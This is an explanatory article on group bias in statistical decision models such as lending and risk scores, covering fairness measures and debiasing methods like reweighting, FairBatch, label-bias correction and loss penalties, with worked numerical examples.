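# Training Decision Models to Reduce Group Bias

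## How a trained model comes to favour one group, and how that is measured

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, extra care or release before trial. Engineers build such a model from records of past cases, each listing a person's features, such as income or address, and the outcome recorded later. The model turns a new person's features into a score, usually an estimated probability of the good outcome, and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or a no. Models built this way often approve, refuse or misjudge people at different rates depending on a protected attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups being compared, such as sex, ethnicity or age. Debiasing methods try to shrink those differences, many by changing how the model trains.

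Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, trace the measurement of group bias to educational testing in the 1960s, where Cleary's 1968 criterion compared the regression lines linking test scores to later results in each group. By the 1970s statisticians had shown that such criteria can conflict. The subject drew wide public attention in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica reported that a popular score for predicting reoffending had different false positive rates for Black and white defendants. The organization behind the score replied that a given score meant the same thing for both races, which can be true even when the false positive rates differ.

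### Training towards the lowest average loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are on the training examples. Under squared loss, an applicant who repaid (outcome 1) and has a score of 0.7 contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The training loss is the average of these terms over all the examples, without regard to group. Gradient descent starts from arbitrary parameters, finds the small change that would lower this average fastest, makes that change, and repeats.

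An invented lender has records of 1,000 past applicants. In group A, 360 of 600 people repaid, so the group's base rate (the share whose recorded outcome is positive) is 60%. In group B, 120 of 400 repaid, a base rate of 30%. Suppose the model's only input is the group, so training sets just two scores, one per group. The average loss in group A at score s is 0.6(1 − s)² + 0.4s², and its slope is 2(s − 0.6). At s = 0.5 the slope is −0.2. If each training step subtracts a tenth of the slope from the score, the score rises to 0.52, then to 0.536, and continues towards 0.6 in shrinking steps. Group B's score falls from 0.5 to 0.46 in the first step, and training ends at 0.3.

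The model reproduces the two groups' base rates, and the cut-off then widens the gap between them. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 50%, it approves all of group A and nobody in group B, so a 30-point difference in repayment becomes a 100-point difference in approvals.

Better training does not fix this. Liu and colleagues studied a model's excess loss, which is the difference between its loss and that of the best possible score that uses both the features and the group. They also measured the model's calibration error within groups, which is the average distance between a score and the actual repayment rate of the people in that group who receive it. They proved that for squared loss this error is at most four times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.0001 allows an average error of at most 4 percentage points. They also proved that when base rates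 differ, a model whose excess loss is close to zero must give the groups different average scores. Ordinary training tends to produce scores that mean the same thing in every group, but it tends to move the model away from equal treatment on most other measures.

### Wrong labels and scarce examples

The base rates in the records may be wrong. Suppose 40 of the 280 people in group B listed as defaulters had repaid their loans, and a clerical error lost the record of their payments. The group's true repayment rate is then 40%, but the records show 30%, and a model trained on them will estimate 30% too. Testing the model on more records with the same error would not reveal the problem.

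In practice, this fault usually comes from recording the wrong thing. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of courts that want to predict crime but have records of arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do. Giving a model more features can then make its predictions of crime worse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will still rate that person the higher risk.

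In the best-known case, a widely used health care algorithm chose patients for extra help by predicting their medical costs. Black patients had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that correcting the fault would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

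The other commonly suspected cause of bias is a shortage of examples from the minority. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, write the training loss as a sum, L = L₁ + L₀, where L₁ collects the terms from the majority and L₀ those from the minority. If the minority supplies 3% of the examples, L₀ is usually a small part of the total, and over most of the range of possible parameters a step that lowers L also lowers L₁, so the model learns the minority's pattern late. In one experiment, on images with a minority of about 3%, they first trained a network on the majority alone and then switched to all the data. Training needed another 469 passes through the data to settle, although the final parameters differed from the majority-only ones by just 0.6%. Stopping early would have produced a model that looked fully trained but ignored the minority.

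The group a model favours can change during training. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, solved the training of a simple linear model exactly and found three phases. The model first favours groups with lopsided labels, then groups whose features vary most, and only at the end does group size determine which group it favours. They saw similar behaviour in deeper networks trained on image data.

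*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested how much wrong labels and scarcity matter by introducing both into the training portions of seven data sets and leaving the test portions unchanged. It measured the gap between groups in true positive rates (the share of actual positives that the model labels positive). Flipping a fifth of women's positive labels in an income data set widened the gap between men and women from 8 points to 21, and flipping all of them widened it to 55. On chest images, the same two steps widened the gap from 1 point to 9 and then 48. By contrast, removing 80% of the disadvantaged group's records changed the gap by no more than 3 points on any data set, and removing all of them widened it significantly in only two of eight comparisons.

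That result probably doesn't contradict the theory. If income predicts repayment in the same way for everybody, a model can learn the rule for group B just as well from examples of group A. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, makes this point about groups that are alike in all relevant respects. Having few examples of a group does harm when the groups need different rules, but in most of the data sets that Ceccon and colleagues used, one rule may have come close to fitting both groups. They also kept the faults they added out of the test data, but not any faults already in the data. Still, the result is a reason not to collect more records of a group without checking the labels. With a fifth of the labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap in six of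 eight comparisons, though mostly by less than the variation between runs.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not remedy the bias, because other features carry the same information. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls these features redundant encodings, known to lenders as proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples.

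Suppose the invented lender removes group membership from the data and keeps only the applicant's district, and that repayment depends only on group. District 2 is home to 20% of group A and 80% of group B. District 1 then holds 480 people from A, of whom 288 repaid, and 80 from B, of whom 24 repaid. In total, 312 of 560 repaid, so training sets the district's score at 55.7%. District 2 holds 120 people from A, of whom 72 repaid, and 320 from B, of whom 96 repaid. That is 168 of 440, for a score of 38.2%. The average score is 0.8 × 55.7 + 0.2 × 38.2 = 52.2% in group A and 41.7% in group B.

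Deleting the group input narrows the gap in average scores from 30 points to 10.5. But at a cut-off of 50%, the lender approves everyone in district 1 and refuses everyone in district 2, so it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Accuracy also falls from 64% to 58.4%. Deletion introduces new errors in the scores as well. The 120 people from A in district 2 score 38.2%, although 60% of them repaid, while the 80 people from B in district 1 score 55.7%, although only 30% of them did.

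A single feature, such as a person's district, is a crude proxy for the group. *Classification* explains that many features, each only faintly related to the group, such as the websites a person has visited, can together identify it with high accuracy. A model trained on them can end up computing nearly the same function as one that has the group attribute as an input. Bad labels also do more damage when the proxies are strong. In the experiments of Ceccon and colleagues, flipped labels did the least damage on the two data sets whose remaining features identified the group least reliably.

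The district pattern also appears in real lending. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 loans that a US online platform made in 2019 with a model that used neither race nor gender. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same features. They used the platform's estimates of race and gender, which were based on applicants' names. The substitute underestimated the risk that Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated the risk for women. Returns were consistent with these errors. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to women returned 9.1%, against 8.3% for men. When they added race and gender to the substitute model, its estimates fitted every group. That model would lower the approval rate for Black applicants by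 3 percentage points and raise it for women by 1.5. Omitting race and gender can therefore help or hurt a group. On this platform, it gave Black borrowers better terms than accurate pricing would have, and women worse terms.

Lenders often remove the proxies as well. Sharma describes institutions that keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, and notes that removal usually reduces predictive accuracy. A lender who removed the district in the example would have nothing left to predict with. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) reports one contrary result, in which deleting the attribute did better than explicit fairness methods on synthetic loan data. The paper suggests that its invented features may have been weaker proxies than real ones, which would explain the result but also mean that real lenders could not rely on it.

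### Measuring the gap

The district model is too simple to show all the measures. In a fuller example, the lender also has income and payment histories, and repayment depends on them. A baseline model trained only for accuracy sorts the same 1,000 applicants into three bands.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: repaid | Group B: applicants | Group B: repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 360 | 288 | 80 | 64 |
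| 40% | 160 | 64 | 80 | 32 |
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 240 | 24 |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, so 80% of the people who scored 80% repaid in each group, and lower scores also match the repayment rates. With a cut-off of 50%, the lender approves the top band.

Write D = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for a recorded repayment and G for the group. P(D = 1 | G = A) then stands for the share of group A that the lender approves. This is the selection rate, and it is 360/600 = 60% in group A and 80/400 = 20% in group B. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

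P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates for both groups, and the baseline's rates differ by 40 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues object to this measure because it ignores who repaid. A lender could satisfy it by approving the same share of each group, choosing carefully in one and at random in the other. A model that made no mistakes would fail the measure, because it would approve the 60% of group A and the 30% of group B who repay.

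The true positive rate looks only at people who repaid. In group A the lender approved 288 of 360, or 80%, and in group B 64 of 120, or 53.3%. Equal opportunity requires these rates to match:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Here the gap is 26.7 points. Nearly half of the reliable borrowers in group B got a refusal, against a fifth in group A.

The false positive rate is the corresponding share among people who did not repay: 72 of 240 in group A, or 30%, and 16 of 280 in group B, or 5.7%. Equalized odds requires both rates to match:

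P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

The baseline meets neither criterion, with a gap of 24.3 points on the second. Whether a positive decision is good or bad for the person depends on the application. A loan applicant wants a positive decision, but in a model that predicts reoffending, a false positive is a person whom the model wrongly marks as dangerous.

Predictive parity turns the condition round and asks how often an approval proves right:

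P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

In both groups 80% of approved applicants repaid, so the gap is zero. The lender can truthfully say that an approval means the same thing in both groups, even though a reliable applicant from group B has a worse chance of getting one than a reliable applicant from group A. The ProPublica dispute involved the same conflict. When base rates differ, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity.

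Calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity either. If the lender lowers the cut-off to 30% for everyone, 352 of the 520 approved applicants in group A repay (67.7%), compared with 96 of 160 in group B (60%). The scores have not changed, but a larger share of approved applicants come from the middle band in group B than in group A.

These measures use only the decision, the recorded outcome and the group, so any fault in the recorded outcomes carries over into every measure except demographic parity. The measures also cannot show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues proved this with two imaginary populations. In one, the best score uses a feature that merely stands in for group membership. In the other, it uses only a feature such as income, which differs between groups and does determine repayment. The score, outcome and group have the same joint distribution in both populations,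 so any test based only on them gives the same result for both.

### Three places to intervene, and group-specific thresholds

Engineers can reduce the gap by changing the data before training, changing the training itself, or changing the cut-offs afterwards without changing the model. Researchers have most often changed the training. Of the 341 publications covered by the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 212 intervened in training, 123 in the data and 56 after training, with some counted more than once.

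Changing the cut-offs is the simplest of these methods and a natural baseline for judging the others. The method set out by Hardt and colleagues keeps the trained model and sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the chosen rates match. To achieve equal opportunity, the invented lender can leave group A's cut-off at 50% and lower group B's to 30%.

| Measure | Group A, cut-off 50% | Group B, cut-off 50% | Group B, cut-off 30% |
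|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 53.3% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 5.7% | 22.9% |
| Share of approvals repaid | 80% | 80% | 60% |

The lender now approves 80 more people in group B, of whom 32 repay and 48 do not, and overall accuracy falls from 78.4% to 76.8%. Equal opportunity now holds exactly, but predictive parity no longer holds. Demographic parity would require the lender to approve 60% of group B, which would mean approving another 80 people from the bottom band, of whom about 72 would default.

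With a finely graded score, a lender can always achieve equal opportunity by setting one fixed cut-off for each group. As a group's cut-off falls from the top of the scale to the bottom, its true positive rate rises from 0 to 100%, so the lender can pick any target rate and find the cut-off in each group that meets it. Equalized odds is harder because the cut-offs have to match two rates across the groups at once, and often no pair of cut-offs does. Hardt and colleagues solve this with a lottery. In each group that needs it, the lender sets two cut-offs, approves everyone above the upper one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability. The lottery can make a group's decisions less accurate but can't make them more accurate than its scores allow, so every group ends up with decisions no more accurate than those for the group whose scores predict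 worst.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" compares ways of setting loan cut-offs on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute and a hypothetical lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. The lender would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single cut-off for everyone, 92.8% with cut-offs that satisfy equal opportunity, 80.2% with equalized odds and 69.8% with demographic parity.

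Hardt and colleagues also proved that if the underlying score is as accurate as the available features and the group allow, no other way of reaching equalized odds can beat cut-offs on that score. Real scores are less accurate than that, so methods that change the training could do better, but only experiments can show whether they do. Cut-offs also require the lender to know each applicant's group when deciding, and to treat two people with the same score differently because of it. Coots and colleagues point out that US lending law prohibits the use of race or gender in such decisions. A method that acts during training can use the recorded groups of past applicants and then score new applicants without asking for their group.

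## Reweighting the training examples

One way to change the training is to change how much each past applicant counts. The engineer gives every record a weight, and training then reduces the weighted average loss

L = (1/n) Σ wᵢℓᵢ

where n is the number of records, ℓᵢ is the loss on record i and wᵢ is its weight. The weight is a plain multiplier, so it also multiplies the record's contribution to the slope. Take a person in group B who repaid and whose current score is 0.5. Under squared loss this record contributes a slope of 2(0.5 − 1) = −1, which pushes the score up. With a weight of 1.6 it contributes −1.6. A weight of 2 has the same effect as a second copy of the record, and a weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting it.

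### Weights computed from the data

The best-known rule comes from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. It needs only the group and the label of each record:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that a combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. In the invented lender's data, 60% of applicants belong to group A and 48% of all applicants repaid. If group and repayment were unrelated, people from A who repaid would make up 0.60 × 0.48 = 28.8% of the records. They actually make up 36%, so their weight is 28.8/36 = 0.80.

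| Group and label | Records | Actual share | Share if unrelated | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 360 | 36% | 28.8% | 0.80 | 288 |
| A, defaulted | 240 | 24% | 31.2% | 1.30 | 312 |
| B, repaid | 120 | 12% | 19.2% | 1.60 | 192 |
| B, defaulted | 280 | 28% | 20.8% | 0.743 | 208 |

The weighted base rate is now 48% in both groups (288/600 in group A and 192/400 in group B). Each group keeps its original total weight, and the base rate of the whole data set stays at 48%.

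Kamiran and Calders were thinking of records of biased decisions, such as an employment bureau's files from years when companies favoured white men for senior posts. They also tried changing some of the labels, and resampling the records for learning methods that cannot use weights. In their experiments, the best results came from relabelling and from a kind of resampling that duplicates or drops borderline cases first. Weighting is still common. IBM's fairness toolkit, AIF360, includes the rule, and the city of Amsterdam reweighted the training data of a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation.

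Engineers can also balance the data by adding or removing whole records, but they may need to change a large number. AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026) reports that exactly balancing COMPAS, the dataset of several thousand defendants behind the ProPublica report, would take more than 182,000 new records, while an approximate solution with nearly the same result would take about 11,600.

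### Balanced data and unbalanced decisions

When the group is the model's only input, the rule closes the gap completely, but the result is useless because every applicant gets the same score. The weighted loss in each group is 0.48(1 − s)² + 0.52s², where s is the group's score, and it is lowest at s = 0.48. The lender therefore refuses everyone at a cut-off of 50% and approves everyone at 45%.

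When the data also include income and payment histories, reweighting may not close the gap at all. The weights remove the link between group and label, but group A still has more people with the features that predict repayment. Suppose the lender retrains on the weighted records, using the baseline model's three score bands as the input. In the top band, weighted repayments total 230.4 in group A and 102.4 in group B, out of a total weight of 438.3, so the model gives everyone in that band a score of 75.9%. If group is also an input, the model gives A and B different scores.

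| Baseline score | New score, group not visible | New score, group A | New score, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75.9% | 71.1% | 89.6% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 29.1% | 58.9% |
| 10% | 15.0% | 6.4% | 19.3% |

If the model does not take group membership as an input, the lender approves the same people as before, and the 40-point gap in selection rates remains. If it does, group B's middle band rises above the 50% cut-off, and the lender makes the same decisions as it did with separate cut-offs of 50% and 30%. The gap in selection rates halves to 20 points, and the two groups' true positive rates happen to match.

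The model that uses group as an input in effect has group-specific thresholds. The weights multiply the odds of repayment by 1.60/0.743 = 2.15 in group B and by 0.80/1.30 = 0.62 in group A. A new score of 50% therefore corresponds to a baseline score of 31.7% in group B and 61.9% in group A. Real models usually fall somewhere between the two cases, because features such as district partly reveal the group.

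In *FairBatch*, Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested the rule on logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The protected attribute was sex, and they measured each gap as the largest distance between one group's rate and the overall rate. On COMPAS, the rule cut the gap in selection rates from 19.2 points to 10.3. On Adult, a US census dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000, it cut that gap from 12.5 points to 5.2 but widened the gap in true positive rates from 5.4 points to 13.4. This is probably because the weights bring selection rates closer together, which can move one group's true positive rate well past the other's when base rates differ.

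### Weights that change during training

Roh and colleagues proposed FairBatch, which checks the model during training and adjusts the weights based on the results, instead of keeping them fixed. Engineers usually train a model on small random batches of records, one batch per step. Drawing a record more often has the same average effect as giving it a larger weight, so FairBatch changes only the make-up of the batches.

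FairBatch takes as input the training records with their groups and labels, the fairness measure to aim for, and a step size α. For equal opportunity, it adjusts one number, λ, the share of draws that come from people in group B who repaid. In the lender's data, λ starts at 12% and the share for group A's repayers starts at 36%. The two shares always add up to 48%, and defaulters always make up the other 52%. After each pass through the data, FairBatch compares the average loss on the two sets of repayers. If the loss is higher in group B, it raises λ by α and lowers group A's share by α. With α at half a percentage point, a batch of 200 would go from 24 repayers in group B and 72 in group A to 25 and 71.

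Equalized odds needs a second λ for the defaulters, and each update changes only the λ with the wider gap. FairBatch has no built-in stopping rule, so the engineer chooses how many passes to make. The engineer can also set a tolerance so that λ doesn't change while the gap is small.

Roh and colleagues proved that with a single λ, each update brings λ closer to the value that gives the smallest gap, until it is within α of that value. The proof assumes that the model trains fully between updates and that the loss has a curvature that deep networks generally lack. There is no such proof for equalized odds or demographic parity.

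In its developers' tests, FairBatch did much better than the fixed weights. On Adult, it cut the gap in true positive rates from 5.4 points to 1.1, while accuracy fell from 84.5% to 84.4%. On COMPAS, the gap fell from 23.9 points to 2.2 with no change in accuracy. Training for demographic parity reduced accuracy more. On Adult, the selection gap fell from 12.5 points to 1.0 and accuracy fell to 82.3%.

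Retraining ResNet18, an existing image network, with FairBatch narrowed its equalized-odds gap from 31.1 points to 22.0 without a loss of accuracy. The network estimated people's ages from photographs, and race was the protected attribute. Throwing away examples until all groups were the same size narrowed the gap further, to 13.9 points, but reduced accuracy.

Other methods use different signals to set the weights, such as which group currently has the highest loss. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) describes a method that learns a separate weight for every record in an outer loop around ordinary training. The method aims for sufficiency, which means that a given score has the same meaning in every group.

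### Weights that correct biased labels

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, treat the recorded labels as a distorted version of true ones. They assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness measure. They also assume that whoever recorded the labels tried to be accurate, so that the records are as close to the truth as their amount of bias allows. ("Close" refers to KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.)

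For demographic parity, it follows that a person's true odds of a positive label are the recorded odds times a constant that depends only on the person's group. Nobody has to identify the wrong labels. Training on the recorded labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people count for more than before. The labels don't change, which Jiang and Nachum consider a legal advantage because a court might regard changed labels as falsified data.

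The constant is unknown, so their algorithm searches for it. It takes the records, the groups, any training procedure that accepts weights, a step size and a number of rounds. Each group has a coefficient λ that starts at zero. In each round, the algorithm subtracts the overall selection rate from the group's selection rate, multiplies the difference by the step size, and subtracts the result from λ. It then gives positive examples in the group a weight of e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and negative examples a weight of 1/(1 + e^λ), and trains the model again. It stops after the set number of rounds, even if the selection rates still differ.

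The lender's baseline model approves 44% of all applicants and 20% of group B, a difference of −24 points. With a step size of 1, group B's λ rises from 0 to 0.24, so its repayers get a weight of 0.56 and its defaulters 0.44. In group A the difference is +16 points, so repayers get 0.46 and defaulters 0.54. Further rounds move the two weights in each group further apart for as long as the gap persists.

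The weak point is the assumption about the true labels, which under demographic parity is that the groups' true base rates are equal. In the earlier example of the clerical error, the true rates were 40% in group B and 60% in group A. The algorithm would correct for the 40 lost payments, but it would also treat the real 20-point difference as a recording error and correct for that too. The records alone cannot show how much of the recorded difference is error.

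Jiang and Nachum tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the true labels are known. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2" and asked for a model that predicted "2" for 10% of images. An ordinary model trained on the altered labels got 88.18% of test images right, their method got 96.16%, and a model trained on the true labels got 97.85%. Their method recovered most of the lost accuracy, but its 10% target was the true share of 2s. A lender who suspects bad labels does not usually know the true repayment rate to use as a target.

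The real data sets had no true labels to check against. On all five, the reweighting method came closer to demographic parity than adjusting the trained model's outputs did, and on three it came closer to equal opportunity. The loss of accuracy varied widely. On Adult, the error rate rose from 14.15% to 16.51% as the demographic parity gap fell from 11.7 points to 0.4. On a data set about crime in US communities, the error rate rose from 11.62% to 30.06%. These rates count disagreements with the recorded labels, so if those labels are as biased as the method assumes, some of the predictions counted as errors are correct, though the rates don't show how many.

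Training a new model in every round also takes time. When Roh and colleagues ran FairBatch and Jiang and Nachum's method on the Adult dataset for equal opportunity, both ended with a gap of 1.1 points, but FairBatch took 47 seconds and Jiang and Nachum's method took 558.

### Searching for better weights

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compared the Kamiran–Calders weights with equal weights and with weights found by a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights, each with one number between 0 and 2 for every combination of group and label. It trains a model with each set, favours the sets with the best mix of accuracy and fairness, and combines and alters them to make the next 20. After 50 generations it has tried 1,000 sets.

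The comparison covered 11 data sets, two of them medical, each randomly split into training and test data 20 times. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees and do not train by gradient descent. Saini and colleagues also trained 1,000 models per split for each of the equal-weight and computed-weight methods, but these differed only in random seed. For each method, they drew a trade-off curve from the test results and measured the area it covered, so a method did well if it produced good models at many gap sizes.

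They repeated this for four pairs of goals. They measured predictive quality by either accuracy or AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They measured fairness by either demographic parity or a measure based on how far a group's false negative rate (the share of actual positives that the model labels negative) is from the overall rate. The table shows the number of data sets on which evolved weights significantly beat both alternatives.

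| Predictive goal | With demographic parity | With false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| AUROC | 7 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

The benefit depended significantly on the fairness measure. Computed weights, meanwhile, did not differ significantly from equal weights on either measure.

Part of this result comes from the design. A thousand different sets of weights will produce a wider spread of models than one set with a thousand random seeds, and a wider spread tends to increase the area being compared. A lender who needs one model with a small gap might still do well with the computed weights, as the COMPAS and Adult selection gaps suggest. The design is less likely to explain the finding about fairness measures, because it was the same for both.

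Saini and colleagues suspect that demographic parity is easier to satisfy, including in ways that help nobody. In their invented example, group A has two people and group B has four. Before reweighting, the model approves nobody in A and three people in B, and it is right about four of the six. After reweighting, it still approves nobody in A, approves only one person in B, and is again right about four. The selection gap falls from 75 percentage points to 25 because two people in B lost their approvals.

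### Why weights fade in large networks

Logistic regression, which both Roh et al. and Jiang and Nachum used for most of their tests, usually cannot fit every training record. Lowering the loss on some records raises it on others, and the weights determine which records the model fits more closely. A large neural network can often fit them all. If it gives every repayer a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0, each loss is zero and stays zero when multiplied by a weight of 1.6.

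Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. This loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the parameters. For a record on the correct side of the model's boundary, the loss is roughly e^(−rm), where m is the record's distance from the boundary and r is the overall size of the parameters. A weight of 1.6 turns this into 1.6e^(−rm), which equals e^(−(rm − 0.47)). The shift of 0.47 matters when rm is 2 but hardly matters when rm is 100. Mathematicians have proved that a linear model's boundary ends up where the margin between the two classes is widest, which depends on where the records lie and not on their weights.

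Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same fading in realistic networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, about the same as for networks with the same weighting but different random starting points (78%). The weights applied to classes rather than protected groups, but the argument about zero losses applies equally to both. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained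 the effect formally.

Stopping training early preserves the influence of the weights. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. Engineers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the training data, but with the most extreme weights, the effect of the weights took more than 100 passes to settle. So weights can matter a good deal in ordinary use, but how much depends on when training ends.

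L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, also restored some of the effect, presumably because it keeps r from growing. So did batch normalization, which rescales the signals between a network's layers, though Byrd and Lipton could not say why. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help. None of this gives an engineer a good way to control the result. Even if the weights are carefully calculated, how much effect they have depends on a stopping time or a penalty chosen for other reasons.

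Removing examples did have a lasting effect in their experiments, since it changes which points the boundary has to separate. FairBatch only changes how often each example appears, so its effect should fade as the effect of weights does. It also relies on comparing training losses. Once these are close to zero for both groups in such networks, FairBatch has almost no difference to correct, even if a gap remains among new applicants.

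Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why the weights help early in training. They trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, it learned to tell the common digits from each other by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all of them by step 70. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, the rare classes take about √R times as long to learn as the common ones, where R is the ratio of their sizes. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size make the learning times roughly equal. The end point is the same with or without weights. This fits Bachoc and colleagues' observation that their network learned the minority's pattern late.

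Another approach is to use weights only where the model is too small to fit every training example. Engineers can do this by keeping a trained network fixed and retraining only its last layer, which has few parameters. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose the weights in this setting. The standard weights may not be the best ones. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) tuned the weights of five existing methods for last-layer retraining and found that tuning for average accuracy often improved accuracy in the worst-off group, and vice versa.

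## Adding a penalty for group differences to the loss

Weights act on the group gap only indirectly. A more direct method puts the gap into the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

The prediction loss is the usual average error. The penalty is zero when the groups' scores match on whatever it measures, and it grows as the scores move apart. The engineer chooses λ, a number of zero or more that sets how much extra prediction error to accept for a smaller difference.

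### One step, and the choice of λ

Suppose a model gives two applicants in group A scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and two in group B scores of 0.5 and 0.3. The average scores are 0.7 and 0.4, so the gap is 0.3. If the penalty is the square of the gap, its slope with respect to each score is 2 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.3 in A and −0.3 in B, because each score makes up half of its group's average. Gradient descent moves each score against its slope. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the penalty alone lowers A's scores to 0.77 and 0.57 and raises B's to 0.53 and 0.33, which shrinks the gap to 0.24.

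The prediction loss also affects the score in the same step. Suppose the applicant with a score of 0.8 repaid. Under squared loss averaged over the four people, the slope for that score is 2(0.8 − 1)/4 = −0.1, which on its own would raise the score. Adding the penalty's slope gives a total of −0.1 + 0.3λ. At λ = 0.1 the score still rises, but at λ = 1 it falls, even though the applicant repaid. In a real model, training uses these slopes to change shared parameters, so it can't move scores one at a time, and the scores of people with similar features move together.

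Over a full training run, λ determines where the two pressures balance. If the group is the only input to the invented lender's model, the final gap in scores is 0.3/(1 + 4.17λ).

| λ | Score, group A | Score, group B | Score gap | Approval gap at a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 100 points |
| 0.24 | 54% | 39% | 15 points | 100 points |
| 0.96 | 50.4% | 44.4% | 6 points | 100 points |
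| 2.16 | 49.2% | 46.2% | 3 points | 0 (nobody approved) |

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) proves a similar result for lenders who set cut-offs. Their best policy shifts from pure profit-seeking at λ = 0 to exact equality as λ grows without limit.

λ has no natural scale, because it depends on the units of the penalty. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, trained models on the Adult census data with the same type of penalty for two fairness measures. They needed a λ of about 0.16 to bring every gap in selection rates within 20 points, and about 12.6 to do the same for true positive rates. Engineers therefore train a series of models with different values and choose among them. If the lender or a regulator later wants a different balance between fairness and accuracy, the engineers have to train again. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with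 Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, try to avoid retraining by training the model's internal features so that changing the cut-off later reduces accuracy less. In their tests, this did about as well as methods that retrain for each balance.

### What the main penalties measure

The simplest penalty, used in the example, is the difference between the groups' average scores. It detects when one group scores higher overall but misses any difference that leaves the averages equal, such as one group's scores being more spread out.

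Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, use the covariance between group membership and a person's distance from the model's decision boundary:

(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)dᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 for people in group A and 0 for people in group B, z̄ is the average of zᵢ, and dᵢ is the distance, positive on the approval side. With two groups, this equals the difference in average distance multiplied by the two groups' shares of the data, so it can miss much the same bias as the difference in average scores. Its advantage is that it keeps the training problem convex for linear models, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a false minimum. Zafar and colleagues put a fixed limit on it, but they note that the same problem can be written with a penalty.

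A penalty for group differences doesn't determine which group's decisions change. On the Adult dataset, the models that Zafar and colleagues tested classified fewer men and more women as positive. On a bank's marketing data, the models narrowed the gap between age groups only by giving the favoured group fewer positive predictions, because that reduced accuracy less.

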